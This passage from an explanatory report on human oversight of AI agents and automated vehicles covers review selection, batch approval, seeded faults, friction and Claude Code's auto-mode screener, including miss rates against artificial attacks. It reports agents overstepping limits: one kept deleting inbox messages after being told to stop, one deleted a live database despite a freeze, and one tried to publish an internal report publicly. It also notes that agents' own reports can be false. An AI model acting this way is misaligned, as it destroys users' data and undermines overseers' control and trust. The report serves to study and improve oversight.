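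But reversibility can be hard to judge. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the tools that AI agents use into five classes. One of its authors reviewed the draft classes of 148 tools, agreed with 75, and moved 67 to a higher class and six to a lower one. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might already have seen the result and who could repair the damage. Deleting a public post, for example, does not help if someone has copied it. Even the revised classes are tentative, because an AI system proposed 139 of them and the reviewer approved those in batches.

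Another approach is to send people the cases the system is least certain about. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) applies this to the review of scientific papers. It divides a review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence, and directs the human reviewer to those where the AI's remaining uncertainty is highest. This saves the reviewer from repeating the whole assessment, but it doesn't catch errors the AI is confident about, which may show up only in the random sample.

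A high chance of error is not always the best reason to review a case either. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI-generated answers by

r × c × h ÷ q

where r is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is how much harm the error would do and q is the cost of the review. They give a wrong number a c of 1 and an h of 1, and a claim that goes beyond its evidence a c of 0.09 and an h of 2. If every review costs the same, an answer with a 50% chance of containing a wrong number scores 0.5, while one with a 90% chance of overstating its claim scores only 0.16.

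Park and colleagues tried this on 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144. Even a perfect selection would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed. The full formula selected 102 errors that their benchmark counted as correctable, while ranking by risk alone selected about 43. But the errors the formula left unreviewed were more serious on average, and in one run they included all 60 overstated claims.

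The formula suits reviewers whose only job is to correct answers, because the benchmark gives no credit for blocking an answer or passing it to a specialist. But a reviewer who can stop a payment has good reason to look at a serious error that they cannot fix themselves.

### Approving a plan or a batch

Designers can also combine several decisions into one. A user might approve the agent's plan, or check all its changes together at the end, instead of approving fifty commands one by one.

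*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. For example, a plan to delete last year's test files may be sensible, but the command that does it may name the wrong folder. The software also has to keep the agent to the approved plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out.

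Reviewing individual commands has the opposite weakness, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. An agent may have good reason to export a customer list and good reason to email a file to a supplier, but it should not email the list to the supplier. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes side by side. A reviewer can then see how the actions combine.

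This works only if the agent has not yet done anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a request that comes after an irreversible action "notification rather than control." To avoid this, the agent could, for example, work on a copy of the files and change the originals only after the review.

The items in a batch also need something in common. A reviewer of fifty changes to one program has to understand their shared purpose only once, whereas fifty insurance claims concern fifty different patients. According to ProPublica's sources, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches and saved time by not opening the files.

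Smaller batches interrupt the user more often but reveal mistakes sooner. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of a 20-step task, a check after step 5 means redoing up to three steps, while a check at the end could mean redoing 18. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people disliked having to confirm everything at the end. In its experiment with 48 participants, confirmation at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% preferred it. Neither figure measures whether participants caught more errors.

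### Limits on what a system may do unasked

Some decisions don't need to reach a reviewer if someone has settled them in advance. Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", a set of reversible actions a named person allows the machine to take within fixed bounds. People then audit a sample of the actions and can stop the machine at any time. A security program might block a suspicious internet address on its own, provided the block expires automatically, but need approval to change the code that logs users in.

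Software has to enforce these limits, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Ghanem describes a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a snapshot and then began separating test data from live data automatically.

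Yan tested whether people without a software background could set useful limits themselves. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, and others had an automated reviewer. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

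The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the rule-writers blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. The rule-writers also did not clearly save time overall, because writing the rules took time.

Most participants had decided little in advance, since they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The rules might have worked better if more participants had chosen "never", but that would also have stopped some actions the user wanted. An organisation can avoid some of this difficulty by having specialists write the rules, but the specialists still have to decide which actions need no further approval.

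An office can limit its reviewers' workload as well as the system itself. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and requiring a response whenever the queue exceeds it. Without such a limit, an office may not notice that the time spent on each review has fallen from six minutes to 36 seconds.

### Automated screening

Software can also check each action just before it happens. In Claude Code's auto mode, routine actions such as reading a file run immediately, and a classifier checks riskier ones against what the user asked for. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user.

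A screener that blocks too much becomes another source of interruptions. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, a quick first check blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. A slower second check of the blocked actions reduced this to 0.4%, but also let more dangerous actions through.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode, against 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if the grading model scored it at 7 or more out of 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic reports that auto mode did better at every severity level it tested.

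The comparison was not randomised. Auto mode became the default only on 14 August 2026, and users may have chosen between the modes according to their work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto explains that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which mistakes do serious damage, and so more serious harm even if the review is just as good. The bias could also run the other way, because people may leave an agent running in auto mode for hours, giving it more chances to do harm.

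The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, then at Anthropic's percentages about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be no safer overall. About half of users also had rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so some "manual" sessions may have included harmful commands that nobody saw beforehand.

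Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, created artificial attacks on the system. The screener missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the screener had very little to prevent, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off.

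A screener may also share blind spots with the agent it checks, especially if the two use similar models. Ghanem writes the probability that an error occurs and escapes the check as

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the probability that the agent makes an error in a given situation, t is the probability that the screener would miss it, E is the average over all situations, and the covariance measures how much b and t rise and fall together. Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of tasks and the screener misses 10% of errors on average. If b and t are unrelated, 0.2% of tasks contain an error that the screener misses. If the screener misses 30% of the errors that this agent actually makes, 0.6% do.

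Ghanem suggests measuring the problem by dividing the screener's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. The ratio is three in this example. Anthropic's screener missed 17% of real unauthorised actions and 11% of planted commands, a ratio of about 1.5. This is weak evidence of shared blind spots because there were few real actions, they were probably harder to judge, and Anthropic may have changed the screener between the two tests.

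A simple rule that blocks every deletion without a backup can catch deletions that a language model would miss, though it covers only deletions. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules alongside auto mode to block the most dangerous commands. Human review is less dependable as a second check. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, testers stopped only six of the 116 that the screener missed.

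### Testing reviewers with known errors

An office that completes 240 reviews a day cannot tell from that count how many errors its reviewers miss, but it can estimate this by adding seeded faults, which are known errors inserted among the real cases. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded faults, their estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way would take nearly 290 seeded faults, or almost five working weeks if the office replaced 12 of its daily reviews with seeded cases.

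The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If they find 45 errors in the 200 selected cases and catch 75%, those cases probably contained about 60. The interval above gives a range of 52 to 75. The random sample needs the same correction, because reviewers will miss some errors there too.

These estimates are reliable only if the seeded faults are about as hard to spot as real errors. If they are easier, the organisation will overestimate its reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest using replays of near misses as well as invented errors. For past cases, they recommend establishing the right answer with plenty of time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The organisation also has to count how many correct cases reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every seeded fault. It must also make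 sure that a seeded fault cannot do damage if a reviewer approves it.

Seeding faults to measure reviewers' performance can also improve it. Becker and colleagues found that people noticed rare targets more often after seeing extra ones, but mostly when the targets were similar. Reviewers may likewise catch more real errors while the seeding continues, and their measured catch rate may fall once it stops. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If an employer uses the results to rank staff, reviewers may concentrate on spotting the planted faults. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed fault with a break, a change of task or retraining.

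Guessing the catch rate can badly distort a design. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases an organisation must send to people to reach a required reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76%.

Suppose an agent gets 70% of cases right and the organisation needs 80%. If reviewers get 90% right, the organisation needs to send them only a random half of the cases. If they get only 80% right, they have to review every case, and the automation saves no review time.

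### Slowing reviewers down

Some designs add friction by making the reviewer do something before approving. For example, the reviewer may have to record a judgement before seeing the system's answer. This keeps the answer from influencing the reviewer's first impression and leaves a record of how often the reviewer and the system disagree.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people online. They looked at photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. These are the results for identifying the ingredient:

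| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Friction made people less likely to follow bad advice, but when the advice was bad, they still did much worse than people with no AI. The three kinds of friction gave similar results, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting.

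Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, friction reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, although a difference this small could be chance. If the drop is real, friction would lower overall accuracy with an AI that is wrong only 2% of the time. Friction could still be worthwhile for irreversible decisions, where missing an error may do far more harm than questioning a correct answer.

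People judging photographs of meals also had little at stake, and they were choosing an answer rather than approving an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions apply to autonomous actions.

Friction also takes up reviewers' time. A 30-second wait on all 2,400 cases would use 20 of the office's 24 hours of daily review time. A wait on only the 80 irreversible cases would use 40 minutes.

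Mitchell and colleagues also propose compulsory breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but do not test these measures. The best evidence for breaks is still Mackworth's Clock Test, in which observers recovered after rest, but the test resembles monitoring more than approval.

A ten-minute break in every hour would reduce the office's capacity from 240 cases to 200. If the cases were equally risky, reviewers would have to catch at least 20% more of the errors in the cases they review, for example 72% instead of 60%, to make up for the lost capacity. The loss is smaller if the office drops its least risky cases.

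Rotation can have a similar cost, because a new reviewer has to learn what the system has been doing. But it can also maintain reviewers' skill if they spend part of their time making decisions without the system. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people.

### Automating approval or redesigning the work

Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that people stop paying attention when they have to approve one prompt after another. Anthropic responds by handing most approvals to software. Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign the work around the overseer, with fewer and better-chosen decisions, deliberate friction, planted errors, breaks, training, and no targets that reward fast approval.

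The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what agents may do, and Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools alone cannot overcome reviewers' fatigue or lack of expertise.

Anthropic's evidence is more direct, but it compares automation with a kind of review that both sides consider inadequate. Its testers approved long runs of prompts without the changes that Mitchell and colleagues propose. Anthropic itself says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

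Yan's experiment suggests that people can do better when they have only a few decisions to make and can easily understand the consequences. Participants who approved each of 18 everyday actions blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with about 54% for the automated reviewer. The difference is well within the margin of error, and neither result is good.

The proposals from Mitchell and colleagues have less evidence behind them. Some, such as planting errors and having people judge before seeing the answer, draw on experiments in other settings, but nobody has shown that the proposals together make people better at supervising agents. Users may also reject them. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and adding friction could increase that share. An employer can require its staff to use a slower process, but a company that imposes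 one on individual customers may lose them.

Mitchell and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* as initial evidence that people dislike designs that add friction. Participants found those designs more complex, but they were not significantly less willing to use them. More worryingly, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design helps people catch more errors.

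Combining the two approaches would address some of their weaknesses. Before auto mode was available, an engineer at Nuro built a screener that approved the roughly 90% of actions that were routine and sent anything sensitive to a person. In the imaginary office, the same split would leave 240 cases, the number its reviewers can check properly. With so few cases, the office could also add some friction to the most serious ones.

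How often reviewers see real danger depends on which cases the screener sends them. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a screener blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. About 18% of the blocked actions are then dangerous, so people who review them will see danger often enough to expect it. Only about one in 9,000 of the actions it lets through is dangerous. The low-prevalence effect would be even stronger for people who had to approve all of these, so it makes more sense to audit a random sample of them and add seeded faults.

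Auditing a sample usually finds a dangerous action only after the agent has carried it out. It can show that the screener needs improvement, but it cannot restore a deleted database. Irreversible actions therefore need approval beforehand, even when the screener classifies them as safe.

Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample of actions within fixed limits will catch more errors than asking people to approve each one. Nobody has tested this directly. To test it fairly, researchers would randomly assign teams to approve every action, to use a screener and audit a sample, or to work under the redesigned conditions, with the same number of reviewer hours for each. They could then plant the same faults in each team's work and compare how many got through, how many harmless actions people or software blocked, and how long the work took.

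## Designing the return of control

Some decisions will come back to people unexpectedly, however well an organisation arranges its reviews. The most important design choice for these cases is what the system does if nobody responds.

Some designs depend on the person responding when the system returns control, so harm follows if that person is asleep, busy or confused. In others, the system moves to a safe state, which it can reach without human help and in which waiting does little harm. A car might stop on the hard shoulder, or an agent might pause before it deletes anything.

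Suppose a fleet of automated cars issues 10,000 requests to take over each day. In 200 cases the driver does not respond in time, and in another 100 the driver responds wrongly. Suppose also that 1% of automatic stops go wrong, perhaps because another car hits the stopped one.

| Design | Incidents a day |
|---|---|
| The car depends on the driver | 200 + 100 = 300 |
| The car requests a takeover and stops if the driver does not respond | 100 + 2 = 102 |
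| The car always stops first and then hands over | 100 |

Stopping only when the driver does not respond removes almost all the harm from missing responses, but none of the harm from wrong ones. Stopping first gives every driver time to think, but it also stops the 9,700 cars whose drivers would have coped. This approach becomes much more attractive if stopping is safer. If only 0.1% of stops failed, it would lead to 10 incidents, while requesting a takeover first would still lead to about 100. An agent can usually stop before deleting a folder because the pause only delays its user, but stopping first is usually too risky for a car on a motorway.

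### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires cars to prompt the driver to take over, and to stop if the driver does not respond. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

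The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem.

The car keeps driving during the demand. It must give a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must strengthen the warning, which must by then include a vibration or similar physical signal if the car is moving. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

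In this manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops where the risk is lowest, if possible braking no harder than 4 m/s². A system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes on the way, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Systems approved only for speeds up to 60 km/h may stop in their lane.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, it must therefore request a takeover at least 524 metres before a planned exit.

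A car can't give ten seconds' warning of an obstacle it has only just detected. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires sensors to detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to stop behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane, so the driver should not have to deal with the most urgent cases. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, the driver had to avoid the wreck.

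The car also has to check whether the driver is available before it needs them. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h in a car that waits as long as the rules allow before the demand and as briefly as they allow afterwards:

| Time since the driver's last sign of being awake | What the car does |
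|---|---|
| 30 s | Warns the driver |
| 45 s | Starts the transition demand |
| 49 s | Strengthens the warning |
| 55 s | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 64 s | Comes to a stop |

The car travels over two kilometres in this time. This design is safe as long as the car can still drive itself, but one that depended on the driver would be dangerous throughout.

The rules are also meant to prevent a driver from taking over without looking. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can also override the system by steering, but the force needed depends partly on how attentive they are. Because these checks only establish where drivers are looking, a driver can pass them without understanding the traffic.

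Each car must record its transition demands, the reasons for them, and any minimum risk manoeuvres. These records could show how often drivers fail to respond, which the published averages of takeover time leave out. They would show much less about how well drivers control the car afterwards, unless there is a collision.

A separate United Nations regulation covers driver assistance systems, which perform only part of the driving and need a driver to supervise them the whole time.

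### Newer rules for automated driving

The times in Regulation No. 157 have probably not changed much since 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an updated list of amendments, summarises four supplements up to June 2025, and none of the summaries mentions the timing of transition demands. The most recent supplement mainly restricts where cars may change lanes. The regulation was on a list of rules that the UN's vehicle forum could amend in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

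On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving, including vehicles with no driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation is not yet binding. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and it fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations notice, 2026).

The new framework distinguishes systems that need a "fallback user", someone who takes over on request, from systems that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If the person is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition" by itself.

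Details of the fallback are still under discussion. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE proposed guidance that all these vehicles should aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. According to another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the working group has not fully explored how the fallback should differ between vehicles with and without a fallback user.

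According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulation also relies less on fixed tests than on monitoring vehicles in use and on the manufacturer's safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. This suits fallbacks, because stopping may be harmless on one road and dangerous on another. But it makes safety depend more on how critically the authorities examine the manufacturer's evidence.

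### Warning earlier and handing back in stages

A system can often give more warning than it does. A car can announce its planned exit at the start of the journey, and an agent that will need approval to switch a shop to a new database can give notice before it begins copying the data. The agent could also check that the responsible engineer will be available and refuse to start if not, much as Regulation No. 157 prevents drivers from activating lane keeping unless they are available to take over.

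Very early warnings have a drawback too. If a car warned its driver about every set of roadworks five minutes ahead but could handle nine out of ten by itself, most warnings would be unnecessary, and drivers would have good reason to start ignoring them.

In a staged transfer, the person takes over one part of the task at a time. An engineer might keep an agent paused while reviewing its work, then approve a single step, and then take over the whole job. An insurer whose software is failing could return the most urgent claims to staff first instead of all of them at once.

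Under shared control, the person and the system act at the same time for a while. Regulation No. 157 allows a limited form, in which the car helps with steering after the driver takes over and gradually reduces this help. The regulation does not set how long the help should last. If drivers need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, as Merat and colleagues found, help that fades within five seconds would leave them unassisted for most of that time.

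People must know who is in control. Regulation No. 157 forbids the car from switching automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling its speed. A driver could easily mistake such a function for full automation. On Air France 447, both co-pilots moved their controls at the same time in the final minute. The case for staged transfer rests mostly on reasoning about how long people need to recover, and much less on direct comparisons with a sudden handback.

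### Returning some work to people regularly

Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine during normal operation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system handled the engines. Midway through the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over.

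Participants in every group missed many automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups that did the ten minutes of manual work noticed significantly more failures afterwards, even though the engine task was automated again. Handling engine faults manually may have reminded them what to look for, much as extra targets helped the searchers in Becker and colleagues' study.

The experiment shows that a short period of manual work can help for the rest of a session, but not whether ten minutes a week would preserve a skill for years.

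*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) describes an experiment in which participants alternated between manual and automated control of a simulated task while also watching a gauge. They performed the main task best with a low level of automation. Intermediate levels improved their situation awareness but did not improve their performance or lighten their workload. Participants watched the gauge better when the main task was automated for more of the time, so returning work to a person can take attention away from their other duties.

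Each return of work is itself a handback, so it should happen when little can go wrong. It can also add errors. Suppose a system gets 2% of cases wrong, a person gets 5% wrong, and an office gives people 500 of its 10,000 cases to decide. They will make 15 more errors than the system would have. If this practice lowers people's error rate during a system failure from 10% to 5%, it prevents more errors than it causes only if they have to take over more than 300 cases during failures.

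The office can avoid the extra errors by having staff decide some cases while only the system's decisions take effect. This still takes staff time, but the office can compare the two sets of decisions to help judge whether staff could still do the work alone.

### Practice and reserve staff

Simulator training can prepare people for rare failures, but everyday manual work will not. If a supervisor meets each of ten kinds of fault about once a decade, four training sessions a year with three faults each would let them practice each kind once every ten months.

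The practice should concentrate on diagnosis. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study struggled with it even when they said they had practised unusual faults, possibly because trainees often know which fault is coming. Trainers can vary the faults, leave some sessions uneventful and sometimes begin in the middle of a problem. To train an engineer who supervises an agent, they could replay an old failure and ask the engineer to continue the work from the log. There is more evidence that people need this kind of practice than that any particular programme provides it.

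An organisation also needs enough people to respond when many systems request help at once. The imaginary taxi company normally has ten remote workers, who can answer 1,200 requests an hour, but a power cut raises demand to 6,000 an hour. If reserve staff take 20 minutes to log in, a backlog of 1,600 requests will build up before they start. With 40 extra people, the team could only keep up with new requests, and the backlog would remain until the power came back. With 50 extra people, the team would clear the backlog in another 80 minutes.

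Even with reserve staff, the cars therefore need a safe state, because they have to wait somewhere until help arrives. Reserve staff also need regular practice, since they do the job less often than the permanent team. The company has to make sure the power cut does not disconnect the reserves as well.

### What a handback message should contain

Regulation No. 157 requires a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and makes explanatory text optional. That makes sense for a driver who may have ten seconds. A person taking over from a software agent may have an hour but know nothing about the last three. Suppose an agent is refunding customers whom an online shop has overcharged when the payment provider stops confirming refunds. A usable message might read:

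> Refunds have been paused since 14:10. Please decide by 16:00.
>
> **Current state:** The agent has stopped sending refunds.
>
> **Done so far:** The payment provider has accepted 403 of 1,240 refunds, worth £8,060.
>
> **Uncertain:** The provider has not confirmed another 9 refunds, worth £180. Sending them again could pay those customers twice.
>
> **Your decision:** Look up the 9 refunds in the provider's records. Then resume from refund 413 or end the run.
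>
> **Time left:** 1 hour 50 minutes. At 16:00 the provider pays out every refund it has accepted.
>
> **If nobody answers:** The run stays paused, and the other 828 customers wait.
>
> **How to undo:** Until 16:00, "Cancel today's refunds" withdraws all of today's refunds. After that, the shop would have to ask customers for the money back.

This takes about half a minute to read. The parts of the message have different degrees of support:

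| Element | Basis |
|---|---|
| Current state | Indirect evidence: people with low situation awareness made slower decisions after an automation failure |
| Actions taken | Evidence that agents' own reports can be false, so the figures should come from the provider |
| What is uncertain | Mixed evidence: listing assumptions helped people spot wrong answers in one small study, but not clearly in a later one |
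| Time left | Indirect evidence: drivers take longer to respond when they have more time |
| Default and how to undo | Reasoning: people need to know what waiting will cost and which mistakes they can correct |

None of this evidence comes from a test of such a message. In a simple experiment, researchers could stop an agent halfway through a task, give some people this message and others only the log, and count how many in each group make the right decision in time.

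The message also depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. If the agent had treated the nine refunds as failed and sent them again, no message would have appeared.

### Claude Code's return to manual approval

Claude Code's auto mode returns control to the user when the classifier's blocks stop the agent from making progress, which Anthropic defines as three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

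One advantage of this design is that a permission prompt can wait. If the user is away, the agent does not carry out the action, and often the only harm is a delay.

The first prompt after the fallback may concern a task that has been running for hours and whose earlier steps the user has never seen. The situation is probably also unusual. In Anthropic's test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such mistakes happened at random, an agent would need to attempt about 5,000 harmless actions to be wrongly blocked twenty times, and three wrongful blocks in a row would be very rare. So a fallback suggests that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same kind of action, and the user needs context to tell which.

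People probably review poorly under these conditions, but this is an inference, since Anthropic has not published any measurements of how people review after a fallback. Someone who returns after a fallback has less context than Anthropic's testers, who approved prompts throughout their sessions, but has also seen fewer prompts and may take the interruption as a warning. Fallbacks probably affect a minority of sessions. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contain any block, and a fallback needs at least three blocks.

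In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any rules in the user's settings that let almost any command run without approval, but it applies them again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic does not explain whether the fallback counts as a switch. If it does, some commands could run without being checked by the classifier or the user, just after the classifier had repeatedly blocked actions.

Anthropic describes a more helpful handback from its own offices. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The user only had to decide about one report and one destination, which is much easier than suddenly having to review every action. A general fallback could work similarly by pausing the agent and showing the blocked actions, the reasons they were blocked and the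 state of the task before asking for further approval.

### When there is no safe state

Some systems have nowhere safe to stop. An aircraft cannot pause in the air. A robotaxi that stops may protect its passengers while blocking an ambulance, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a database may leave a shop unable to take orders.

Designers can sometimes create a temporary safe state. A backup system could keep an aircraft level at a steady thrust while the pilots work out what has failed, provided it uses sensors that the fault has not affected. The database agent could work in small steps that each leave the shop running, or restore the old database if nobody responds. Designers then need to check whether the safe state lasts long enough for a slow responder, not just an average one.

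Fleet operators also have to plan for many vehicles stopping at once. One car on the hard shoulder does little harm, but a hundred cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights have failed can close part of a city. The operator therefore has to test what happens when the whole fleet has the same problem, and limit the number of cars to what its staff and the roads can handle. It should also agree with the emergency services in advance on how to move a stopped car.

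Ghanem wants people to keep last-resort authority to halt automated systems, because an attacker or a shared fault may have compromised every automatic check. But this authority is of little use if halting is dangerous, so someone also has to prepare for the halt.

If the system has no safe state that it can hold even for a short time, the case for deployment depends on people taking over successfully, and the organization operating the system should have to show that they can. Suppose an aircraft system hands back control once in 10,000 hours, and the regulator accepts one resulting accident in a million hours. To meet that limit, crews must fail in no more than one handback in 100. To show this with 95% confidence, the organization would need about 300 surprise tests with no failures.

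An independent backup that handles nine out of ten failures would reduce handbacks to one in 100,000 hours. Crews could then fail in one handback out of ten, and about 30 successful tests would be enough to show that they meet this limit. But the operator would also have to prove that the backup works and test crews on the faults it cannot handle, which are probably the hardest.

These tests should use ordinary crews with long experience of the automation. In service, the crew also needs to stay involved in the task, practise regularly, and have working instruments and controls that do not depend on the failed system. If the operator cannot provide this, it should restrict the system to conditions in which a safe state exists, or leave that part of the work to people from the start.
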